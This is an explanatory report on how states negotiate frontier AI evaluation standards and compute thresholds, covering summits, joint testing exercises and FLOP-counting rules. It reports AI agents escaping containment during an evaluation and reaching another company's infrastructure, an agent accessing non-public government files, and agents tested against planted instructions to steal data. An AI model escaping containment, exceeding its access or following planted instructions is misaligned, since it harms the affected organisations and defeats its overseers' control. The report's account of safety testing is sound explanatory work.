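# How States Negotiate Standards for Evaluating Frontier AI and for Measuring and Limiting Compute

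## What states are negotiating, and where

Since November 2023, governments have negotiated how to test the most capable AI models and, far less often, how to measure, report or limit the computing power behind them. They meet in several forums with overlapping memberships. By 4 December 2026, these forums had produced declarations, joint testing exercises, a scientific panel at the United Nations and one treaty, which had not entered into force. No binding global agreement on either subject was in force then.

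### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when the first summit met in 2023 but has long since been surpassed. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, a tester might place a model in a sealed copy of a company's network and count the machines it breaks into. A *standard* is an agreed way of doing or measuring something, whether binding or not. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard published in December 2023 on how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses.

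*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI models, or the chips that supply it, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. The United States lets Nvidia sell some H200s to China under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying 3.7 by 1.2, and engineers measure training compute by counting these operations. Ten thousand chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. A general-purpose model above that threshold counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise, and the developer must evaluate it and report serious incidents.

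To agree on evaluation, states would have to settle who tests a model, when, with how much access, and whether another country accepts the result. To agree on compute, they would first have to settle how to count it, and then what to require based on the count, which could be a report to a regulator, a licence or a limit on the amount used.

### Why governments want common rules

The firms that build frontier models are mostly in the United States and China, but people and governments use the models nearly everywhere, so a fault in one country's testing can do harm in another. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes two such cases from 2026. In July, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during an evaluation at OpenAI and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September,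 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A government review found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data. Both incidents happened during testing, before any customer had the systems, so rules that apply only once a system is sold would not have covered them.

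One government's rule can also affect users in other countries. In June 2026, a US directive required the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that their safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and switched both models off for all users for 18 days.

Separate national rules also lead to duplicated work and gaps in testing. Biometric Update summarises a paper of 16 November 2026 in which Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University compared the United States, the European Union and Saudi Arabia. He found preventive rules forming in all three, with different scope, legal force and enforcement. Within the United States, a voluntary federal process exists alongside binding duties under Californian law. A developer that sells in all these markets may have to run much the same test several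 times, while a danger that no regime covers goes untested. These gaps also matter to other countries because nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, once a developer has published them.

Some governments join the talks for other reasons, and some would rather have no common rules. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk under independent oversight at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. President Trump told the same session that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. Emmanuel Macron of France wanted each region to have its own computing power and the means to audit the models it uses. Lee Jae Myung of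 South Korea was more concerned about who would share in the gains.

Some developing states have also asked whether "safety" is a way of keeping them from the technology. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, said on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that they raised this during talks on the Global Digital Compact, a UN text on digital cooperation that governments adopted in 2024. Dwan, who worked on the compact, sees more agreement on safety and risk management now, but calls it very new.

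### Bletchley, the starting point

The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They placed a strong responsibility for safety testing on developers and promised to work on suitable metrics and testing tools. The Declaration left each country free to choose its own approach, and it set no pass mark for tests and no figure for compute.

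Other agreements and announcements around the summit shaped later forums as much as the Declaration's text did. At this first meeting, the work was already split between two groups of governments. A wide group that included China signed the general text, while a smaller group without China agreed with leading developers on a role for governments in testing models before and after release. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, public bodies that employ people to do this testing. The summit also commissioned a scientific review under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

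### The forums

Eight settings matter for this report. Some are technical standards bodies, in which governments do not sit directly. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) run a joint committee on AI whose members are national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts.

| Forum | Members | Task | Kind of output |
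|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits: Bletchley (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025), New Delhi (2026) | Governments that the host invites, with companies and researchers | Set a shared agenda, at first mainly on safety | Declarations; voluntary company commitments |
| The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") | At its founding in 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Compare and improve methods of evaluation | Joint tests; shared technical guidance |
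| G7 and OECD | Seven large industrial democracies with the EU (G7); 38 mostly high-income states (OECD) | Maintain a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI; collect developers' reports on how they follow it | Voluntary code; published reports |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; the EU and 11 non-members joined the negotiation | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is in use | A treaty, open to states outside Europe |
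| United Nations | 193 states | Assess the science; give all states a place to discuss AI governance | Resolutions; an annual scientific report; the Global Dialogue |
| US–China talks | The two governments | Exchange views on risks; set up a channel for AI incidents | Statements by each side |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, the American and Chinese ones included | Write technical standards for AI | Voluntary international standards |
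| CEN-CENELEC | Standards bodies of 34 European countries | Write standards in support of the EU AI Act, chiefly for high-risk systems | European standards; a company that follows one has a presumption of compliance once the European Commission has cited it |

The United States belongs to every forum in the table except the Council of Europe and CEN-CENELEC. China was not a founding member of the Network, which is made up of government testers, and it does not belong to the G7 or the OECD. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, therefore meet in four other settings, none of which is a network of government testers: the summits, the UN, their own talks and, through their standards bodies, ISO/IEC.

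The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Eleven non-members, including the United States and the Vatican, took part in the two years of negotiation over its AI treaty, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

The United Nations has the widest membership and the longest history with the subject. Dwan dates its discussions to 2013, when a human rights rapporteur raised the question of autonomous weapons. The General Assembly created the UN's two main bodies for AI governance, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in August 2025. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the Panel's 40 members and lost by 117 votes to 2. It called both bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according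 to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also writes technical standards, and developing countries have a large presence there. Biometric Update counts 29 delegations from World Bank client countries among the 42 at the June 2026 plenary of the ITU's security study group. The group's items on AI agents rose from 8 to 25 in a year. They mostly concern how to identify an agent, limit its permissions and suspend it, which is a narrower subject than what a frontier model can do.

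No international forum is dedicated to compute. The existing rules are national or EU law, including thresholds such as the one in the EU's AI Act and US controls on chip exports, which the Commerce Department tightened again on 16 November 2026. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen three days later, neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said before the meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

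### From Bletchley to December 2026

- 1–2 November 2023: Twenty-eight countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration.
- 17 May 2024: The Council of Europe adopts its Framework Convention on AI, which opens for signature in September.
- 21–22 May 2024: At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promise to publish the levels of risk at which they would hold a model back.
- 20–21 November 2024: The Network meets for the first time, in San Francisco, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes; it takes its present name in December 2025.
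- 10–11 February 2025: The Paris summit ends with a declaration that the United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign.
- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- February 2026: The General Assembly appoints the Panel, and New Delhi hosts the fourth AI summit.
- March 2026: The European Parliament backs EU ratification of the Council of Europe convention by 455 votes to 101, as Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* reports.
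- 21 September 2026: Finland and Norway launch *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two leaders sign it, those of the United States and China not among them.
- 25–26 September 2026: Washington and Beijing announce a standing dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents; Singapore proposes a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards.
- 18–20 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. Back in Washington, Trump announces "joint guardrails" on AI, with no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).
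- By 25 November 2026: The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approves a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions.
- 14–15 December 2026 (scheduled): The G20 leaders meet near Miami; on the 15th the UN General Assembly holds an informal plenary on responsible AI in New York.
- May 2027 (scheduled): The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets.

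Russia proposed the Second Committee's draft, which supports the Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The European Union had welcomed the Panel in February. In November it objected to the draft alongside the United States, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A committee's draft still needs a vote in the full Assembly.

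G20 leaders meet in Miami in December (1news.az, *U.S. State Department names topics of G20 leaders' summit in Miami*). The American presidency has cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks, and innovation in AI is one of three main themes for the summit, along with deregulation and energy, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The organisers of the New York plenary, also in December, want to build political support for the Global Dialogue in May.

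On 4 December 2026, none of the few candidate texts was a binding global agreement on frontier AI evaluation or compute. Summit declarations have no legal force, as AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, noted in a 10 November report cited in Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). UN General Assembly resolutions on these matters are recommendations. Singapore's convention was still a proposal. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiating it. The EU AI Act is binding, including on foreign developers that sell in the EU, but it is the law of only one bloc.

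The Council of Europe convention needs five ratifications, and in September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait that starts with the fifth ratification. Even if four more had arrived before the end of September, the earliest possible date would have been 1 January 2027. The convention does not set a test for frontier models or a limit on compute.

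## Evaluation standards: what governments would have to agree on

An evaluation standard can settle six matters, and governments can agree on some of them while leaving the rest open. Suppose two countries test whether a model can break into a company's network. Their testers first need a shared vocabulary, so that both mean the same thing by "evaluation" or "agent". They also need a method, which fixes the tasks, the number of attempts and the tools the model gets, and rules for reporting, so that a reader in one country can tell what a tester in the other did. To decide whether a result is dangerous and how to respond, governments would also have to agree on a danger line (the result that counts as dangerous) and a consequence (what the developer or regulator must do once a model crosses it). Finally, they would have to decide on mutual acceptance, meaning whether one state relies on a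 test run by another state's institute or insists on its own.

| Part of a standard | Question it settles | Agreement by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What do the terms mean? | Shared definitions within the Network; usage elsewhere varies |
| Method | How should a tester run the test? | Shared advice on automated tests of capability; none yet on agents |
| Reporting | What must the tester disclose? | Shared principles; no common template |
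| Danger line | Which result counts as dangerous? | None |
| Consequence | What must happen after that result? | None outside EU law |
| Mutual acceptance | Does one state rely on another's test? | None outside the EU |

### The Network and its areas of consensus

Most of the agreement on vocabulary, method and reporting comes from the Network. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the US standards agency NIST, founded it in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The institute is the US government's centre for testing AI and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2025, Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February, the American one became CAISI in June, and the Network dropped "safety" from its name in December, when CAISI hosted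 the members in San Diego. The United Kingdom became the Network's coordinator for 2026.

British and American officials describe the Network's purpose differently. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), presents shared measurement as a basis for trust in AI and for its wider use. NIST adds that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will advocate for US interests there. A government with those aims can readily share advice on how to run a test, but it would presumably find it harder to let a foreign institute's result decide what happens to an American model.

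On 13 February 2026 the Network published eight areas of consensus. Its members agreed that evaluators should:

- state what a test is for before they develop or run it;
- disclose enough about their methods for others to repeat the work;
- fit the set-up to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use;
- check quality both in the design and in the results, for instance by reading transcripts;
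- describe each evaluation separately in their reports;
- put the main findings in words that a non-specialist can follow;
- support the validity of results with estimates of uncertainty and realistic test conditions;
- consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

These are sound rules, and a tester could keep all eight without ever saying whether a model is dangerous.

The members also listed five open questions. They had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a *risk model*, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. They were unsure what to prioritize when money and staff are short, how much to publish when the details could help someone misuse a model, and how flexible a reporting template should be. They also had no agreed way to test whole AI systems, in which a model works with tools and other software.

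By July 2026 members had written papers on three of the five, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons. France's institute advised evaluators to ask first which decision a test would inform and what result would change it. Singapore's institute discussed testing whole systems. UK AISI lists no paper on templates or risk models. The lack of a paper on risk models matters more for setting a danger line, because a regulator can do little with a score until someone has worked out what harm a model with that score makes possible.

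### The best-practice document of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for third-party evaluators, meaning firms and public bodies that test models they did not build. It covers automated capability tests, in which a computer program or another AI model marks the tested model's performance on an existing benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks).

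The evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test and the ability it should measure. The evaluator then chooses a benchmark, checking that its questions measure that ability, that they are hard enough to tell strong models apart, and that the answers are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. The next step is elicitation, in which the evaluator tries out prompts and settings to draw out the model's ability. The Network warns against tuning the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, because this would inflate the score. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for first trials, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should also keep full logs, check a sample of machine-marked answers against human marks, and watch for models that cheat or that behave differently when they detect a test.

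The Network lets evaluators choose many settings themselves but asks them to record and justify their choices. For example, they may test a model with its safeguards on or off if they say which and why. Scoring should be the same for all the models being compared, but prompts can differ, since a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. This flexibility makes sense scientifically, but it also means that two institutes can both follow the document and publish different scores for the same model.

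The glossary at the end of *Best Practice* is the nearest thing governments have to a common vocabulary for these tests, but it has limits even among the Network's ten members. The Network built its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, a US draft that uses the term "performance optimisation" for elicitation. *Best Practice* also notes that other testers often say "benchmark" where the Network says "evaluation", and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise.

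The Network left out how to interpret results and how to build new tests. It also left out red-teaming (attacks on a model's safeguards), tests of agents, assessments that need specialist expertise, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It left out human uplift studies too, which measure whether people do a task better with the model than with, say, a web search. Much of the evidence governments would want about severe risks comes from these kinds of test. For example, uplift studies can measure whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen, and propensity tests can provide part of the evidence on whether it might escape human control.

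Immature science would explain many of these gaps. Testing agents raises further problems with reliability and setup, and the Network plans to turn to agents next. The Network also wrote for newcomers, who will probably start with automated tests.

The rival explanation, that members avoided what divides them, is most plausible for the interpretation of results. EU law attaches duties to judgments about risk, while CAISI's task is to help industry develop voluntary standards, so a common reading of scores could strengthen one member's rules and make another's harder to defend. Immaturity is also a weak explanation for red-teaming, which British and American government testers have practised for years. On balance, immaturity explains the gaps on agents, propensity and uplift well, but the gap on interpretation poorly. Avoidance is still only an inference from these gaps, because no public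 record shows one member proposing a common reading of results and another refusing it.

### The third joint testing exercise

The Network's joint tests give the best evidence of how unsettled evaluation methods remain. Members ran exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and a third, on agents, in mid-2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports the third in full. It lists nine of the Network's ten members as participants. The United States is not listed, although the cybersecurity testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark. The organisers wanted to learn about methods more than about the models, whose names they withheld.

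Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models, working as agents, 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Model A was larger, and its developer had not published its weights, while Model B was smaller and open. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real damage. In some tasks a malicious user made the request, and the agent passed by refusing. In others the user was innocent, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to steal data or money, and the agent passed if the planted instruction failed. In a third group an innocent user made a vague or risky request, and the agent had to finish the job safely or ask for clarification.

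Human annotators gave Model A an average pass rate of about 46% and Model B about 23%.

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Japanese | about 52% | about 25% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Mandarin Chinese | about 39% | about 27% |
| Telugu | about 33% | about 14% |

The Japanese and Mandarin figures are weighted averages of the results for each type of task, and the Telugu ones are calculated from the reported gap with English. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little. Even the English score for Model A varies between the report's national chapters, from 57% in Canada's to about 60% in France's and South Korea's.

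Model A was safest in English, but Model B did better in French, Hindi and Mandarin than in English. Both models refused an English request to pose as a mobile-phone company and send a customer a fake link for changing a PIN, but carried out the same request in Telugu. A higher pass rate did not always mean a safer model. When an innocent user's task contained a planted instruction, the models did better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

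Two other models, C and D, judged the agents' behaviour. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Model C disagreed with human annotators about 23% of the time on average, and Model D about 28%. Across languages, the rates ranged from 15% to 36% for C and from 23% to 41% for D. The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as innocent.

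Such errors can change a result substantially. In the Japanese team's comparison, one agent passed 28% of the innocent English tasks according to human annotators and 72% according to a judge model. On English tasks with planted instructions to leak information, another agent passed 84% according to the annotators and 28% according to the judge model. Human marking was also imperfect, since annotators had to decide questions such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. A standard that allows machine judges would therefore have to specify how often people must check them and whose view of harm the checkers should apply.

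UK AISI led the cybersecurity strand. Testers from Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models, E and F, on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from the InterCode benchmark. In each task, the model had to find a hidden string by breaking a code or exploiting a weakness. The testers started from a common set-up with ten attempts per task, then changed one setting at a time.

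The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Under one common set-up, Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on InterCode and about 11% on Cybench. Neither changing the prompt nor removing a single tool had a significant effect in the main statistical analysis. Doubling the limit on *tokens* (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no gain, but this may not hold for stronger models. In *Best Practice*, the Network cites later UK AISI work in which higher token limits raised success rates in cyber tasks.

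Raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, lowered one model's performance but not the other's. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as E in their detailed results but as F in their key findings. The figures for each temperature in the detailed results support E.

Faults in the test environment also lowered some scores. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task's instructions were to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four failures in ten attempts. A regulator who saw only the final percentage would have mistaken those failures for a limit of the model's ability.

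### When two institutes run the same test

South Korea and Singapore then tried a narrower exercise, in which both institutes tested the same models on the same tasks with separately built software. The agents did routine office work, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund, and had to avoid leaking private data. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports the first round, which covered 11 scenarios, each run ten times per model. The strongest model was fully correct and fully safe in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of South Korea's. The second model scored 14% and 3%, and the third 2% and 0%.

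The two institutes ranked the models in the same order but disagreed widely on how good they were. Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and in the *scaffolding*, the software that connects a model to its tools and its user. The marking probably did not cause the gap, because when people rechecked a tenth of the runs, they disagreed with the machine judge at almost the same rate in both countries, about 18% of the time on safety. The servers, prompts and surrounding software all differed at once, so nobody can say which difference contributed most to the gap.

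A second round used 12 scenarios and a new set of models. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes shared several elements, including the marking criteria and the model that acted as judge, but used different software. In Singapore's, the agent talked directly with a model playing the user, while in South Korea's it had to call a tool to ask the user anything. On the six scenarios Singapore designed, Model B was fully correct and safe in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore and 21 of 60 in South Korea. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Runs of the same scenario are not fully independent, so the true probability is higher.

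Nearly all of that gap came from how well the model did the job, since it met every safety criterion in all 60 runs in Singapore and in 59 of 60 in South Korea. The top model on the six Korean scenarios also differed, with Model B meeting the largest share of the correctness criteria in Singapore and Model A in South Korea. The institutes were friendly and had designed the exercise together. Governments that distrust each other would have more reasons to blame a surprising result on the tester.

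### A worked example: one model, two verdicts

Such differences would affect any threshold for calling a model dangerous. Suppose two governments agree to treat a model as dangerous if it solves at least 50% of 60 network-attack tasks. Each government's institute gives the same model five attempts at each task, and both get identical results. The model solves 18 tasks on every attempt, 18 on two of the five attempts, and 24 on none.

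The first institute counts successful attempts. The model succeeded in 18 × 5 + 18 × 2 = 126 of 300 attempts, or 42%, which is below the line. The second institute counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds. The model solved 36 of 60 tasks by this method, or 60%, which is above the line. The Network's guidance allows either method, as long as the evaluator explains the choice.

The right count depends on the attacker. Someone who can retry freely needs only one success in five attempts, so the second count fits better. The first count fits better for an intruder who would be exposed by a single failure. The governments would therefore need to agree on a risk model before the 50% figure meant the same thing to both.

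They would also need a rule for uncertainty. If the 60 tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the 95% confidence interval around the first institute's 42% runs from about 31% to 53%, so the model might belong above the line even on the more lenient count. Someone would have to decide whether the developer must show that its model is below the line or the regulator must show that it is above.

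Differences in set-up could widen the gap. Suppose the first institute leaves the model's safeguards on, and the model refuses six tasks that it would otherwise solve every time. Its score there drops to 96 successes in 300, or 32%, compared with 60% at the second institute, even though neither institute has made an error.

### The Seoul plan for shared thresholds

On 22 May 2024, at the end of the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China did not sign. The ministers agreed to work out together at what point a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Their examples of what might count included a model that gave real help to a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight.

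No agreed set of thresholds appeared before the Paris summit, and the declaration adopted there contained none. Companies set most of the existing thresholds for severe risks after their promise at Seoul, and each chose its own.

In those nine months, France broadened its summit's agenda to include more on jobs, public-interest AI and the environment. A new US administration, less willing to accept international rules on AI, took office three weeks before the summit. There was also a technical obstacle, because the ministers wanted thresholds for abilities that no institute could yet measure in a way that others could reproduce. The record does not show which of these mattered most, but later events count against a purely technical explanation. The Network went on to publish guidance on methods despite many open questions, but excluded the interpretation of results from that guidance.

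### American, European and Chinese guidance

Meanwhile, the three largest regulatory powers have each written guidance of their own, with different purposes.

NIST AI 800-2 is closest to the Network's approach. CAISI released the draft for comment in early 2026 as voluntary advice on automated benchmark tests. It sets no threshold for danger and no consequences for crossing one. The Network took from it the three principles behind its test protocols: comparability, realistic conditions and control of costs. NIST notes that the Network's consensus reflects much of CAISI's work. The United States has thus had a large influence on the common method, though it is not listed as a participant in the largest joint test.

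The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to show that their evaluations have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Developers must also define levels of risk in advance, state which ones they would accept, and act if the results show that a model exceeds them. The EU therefore requires a limit on acceptable risk but leaves each developer to propose it, subject to review by the AI Office.

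China has used numerical pass marks for longer, though mainly for a different danger, illegal or politically forbidden content. In February 2024 its national committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, issued requirements for public chatbots and similar services. A provider must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and have people check the answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2025, covers severe risks more fully, including loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It offers principles for grading risks but no comparable pass mark. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, had proposed red and yellow lines for frontier models that July, but their framework is voluntary and not a state standard.

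A developer could satisfy one of these texts and learn little about whether it complies with another. A benchmark score produced by following NIST's draft would not show the EU's AI Office that the developer had set acceptable levels of risk, and passing China's content test would provide no evidence about cyberattack risks.

Governments can accept each other's test results while keeping different rules. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, approved bodies on one side can certify telecommunications equipment against the other side's requirements. Frontier AI testing could work similarly, with one institute running the test and each government deciding which results it considers dangerous. Test set-ups would have to be similar enough that a model scoring 35 out of 60 in one country did not score 21 out of 60 in another.

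## Compute standards: thresholds, chip rules and caps

A count of arithmetic operations looks easier to agree on than a test score, because two people counting the operations in the same training run should get the same total. Several governments already use such counts in their laws. But "compute standard" covers three kinds of rule, which measure different things.

| Rule | What it measures | Purpose | Who uses or proposes it |
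|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations that go into training a model | Pick out the developers that owe extra duties | The EU, South Korea, California and New York; the US federal government until January 2025 |
| Chip-performance measure | Speed of a single chip | Decide which chips need an export licence | The United States |
| Compute cap | Operations in a training run, or the speed of a group of chips | Stop anyone from going beyond a limit | Researchers and campaigners; no state applies one to its own developers |

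A developer that crosses a compute threshold may continue training if it meets the extra duties, whereas a cap would require it to stop. An export rule applies to the chip, regardless of what the buyer trains on it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, regardless of how much compute went into the model, and use none of these measures.

### Counting a training run

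Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens the model reads during training. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

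For a *dense* model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ threshold in American state law. Austria's regulator RTR puts Meta's Llama 3 405B, which is about this size, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

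A developer can also estimate compute from its chips by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice. An H200 has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 16,000 H200s would take about 66 days to perform the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

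The formula is harder to apply to a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts, because N could be the number of active parameters or of all parameters. Suppose such a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them on any one token, and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Counting only active parameters gives 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Counting all parameters gives 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the American one.

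Active parameters give a better estimate of the computation done, because idle parameters perform no operations. The Commission offers the short formula only for some dense models. For other models, it tells developers to multiply the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, so only active parameters count. A treaty that adopted "6 × N × D" without defining N would allow estimates of this model's compute to differ by a factor of twenty.

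### What else a counting rule must settle

Even with N defined, the second model is close enough to the 10²⁵ threshold for smaller choices to matter. The Commission allows a developer's estimate to be off by 30% in either direction. A developer could therefore honestly report 8.8 × 10²⁴ when the true figure is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

States would also have to decide which activities count as training. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it lists several exceptions.

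| Activity | Counted under the Commission's guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including what the developer throws away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the models whose weights a developer merges into a new one | Yes |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one (*distillation*) | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers | No |
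| Evaluations, red-teaming and failed experiments | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named; the general rule suggests yes |

*Synthetic data* is training material that an AI model has produced. Suppose the developer of the second model used a model with the same number of active parameters to generate 15 trillion tokens, then included the best tenth in the second model's 30 trillion training tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the whole batch took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including that compute brings the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵, just above the EU threshold. Counting only the compute for the tokens the developer kept would bring the total to 9.0 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. If the developer had made all the synthetic data public, it could have excluded the compute used to generate it.

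In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Both the attempts and the resulting changes to the model's weights use compute. The Commission says that developers should count any compute that contributes directly to those changes. Its treatment of private synthetic data suggests that the attempts count too, even the failed ones, but it does not say so explicitly. California's law includes reinforcement learning in the total but does not specify whether the attempts count. As developers spend more of their compute on this stage, how they count the attempts could determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

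In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a large one and can acquire some of its abilities, yet the Commission does not count the large model's training compute toward the small model's total. Counting it would also cause problems, because a small model's total would then include the enormous amount of compute used to train a larger model that may belong to another company.

When the original developer trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. When another company modifies the model after release, the Commission's guideline makes that company responsible as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the dense model above, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about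 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that modifies the dense model using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore take on a provider's duties if it cannot estimate the original compute, but not if it can. The Commission expects few modifications to reach these levels at present.

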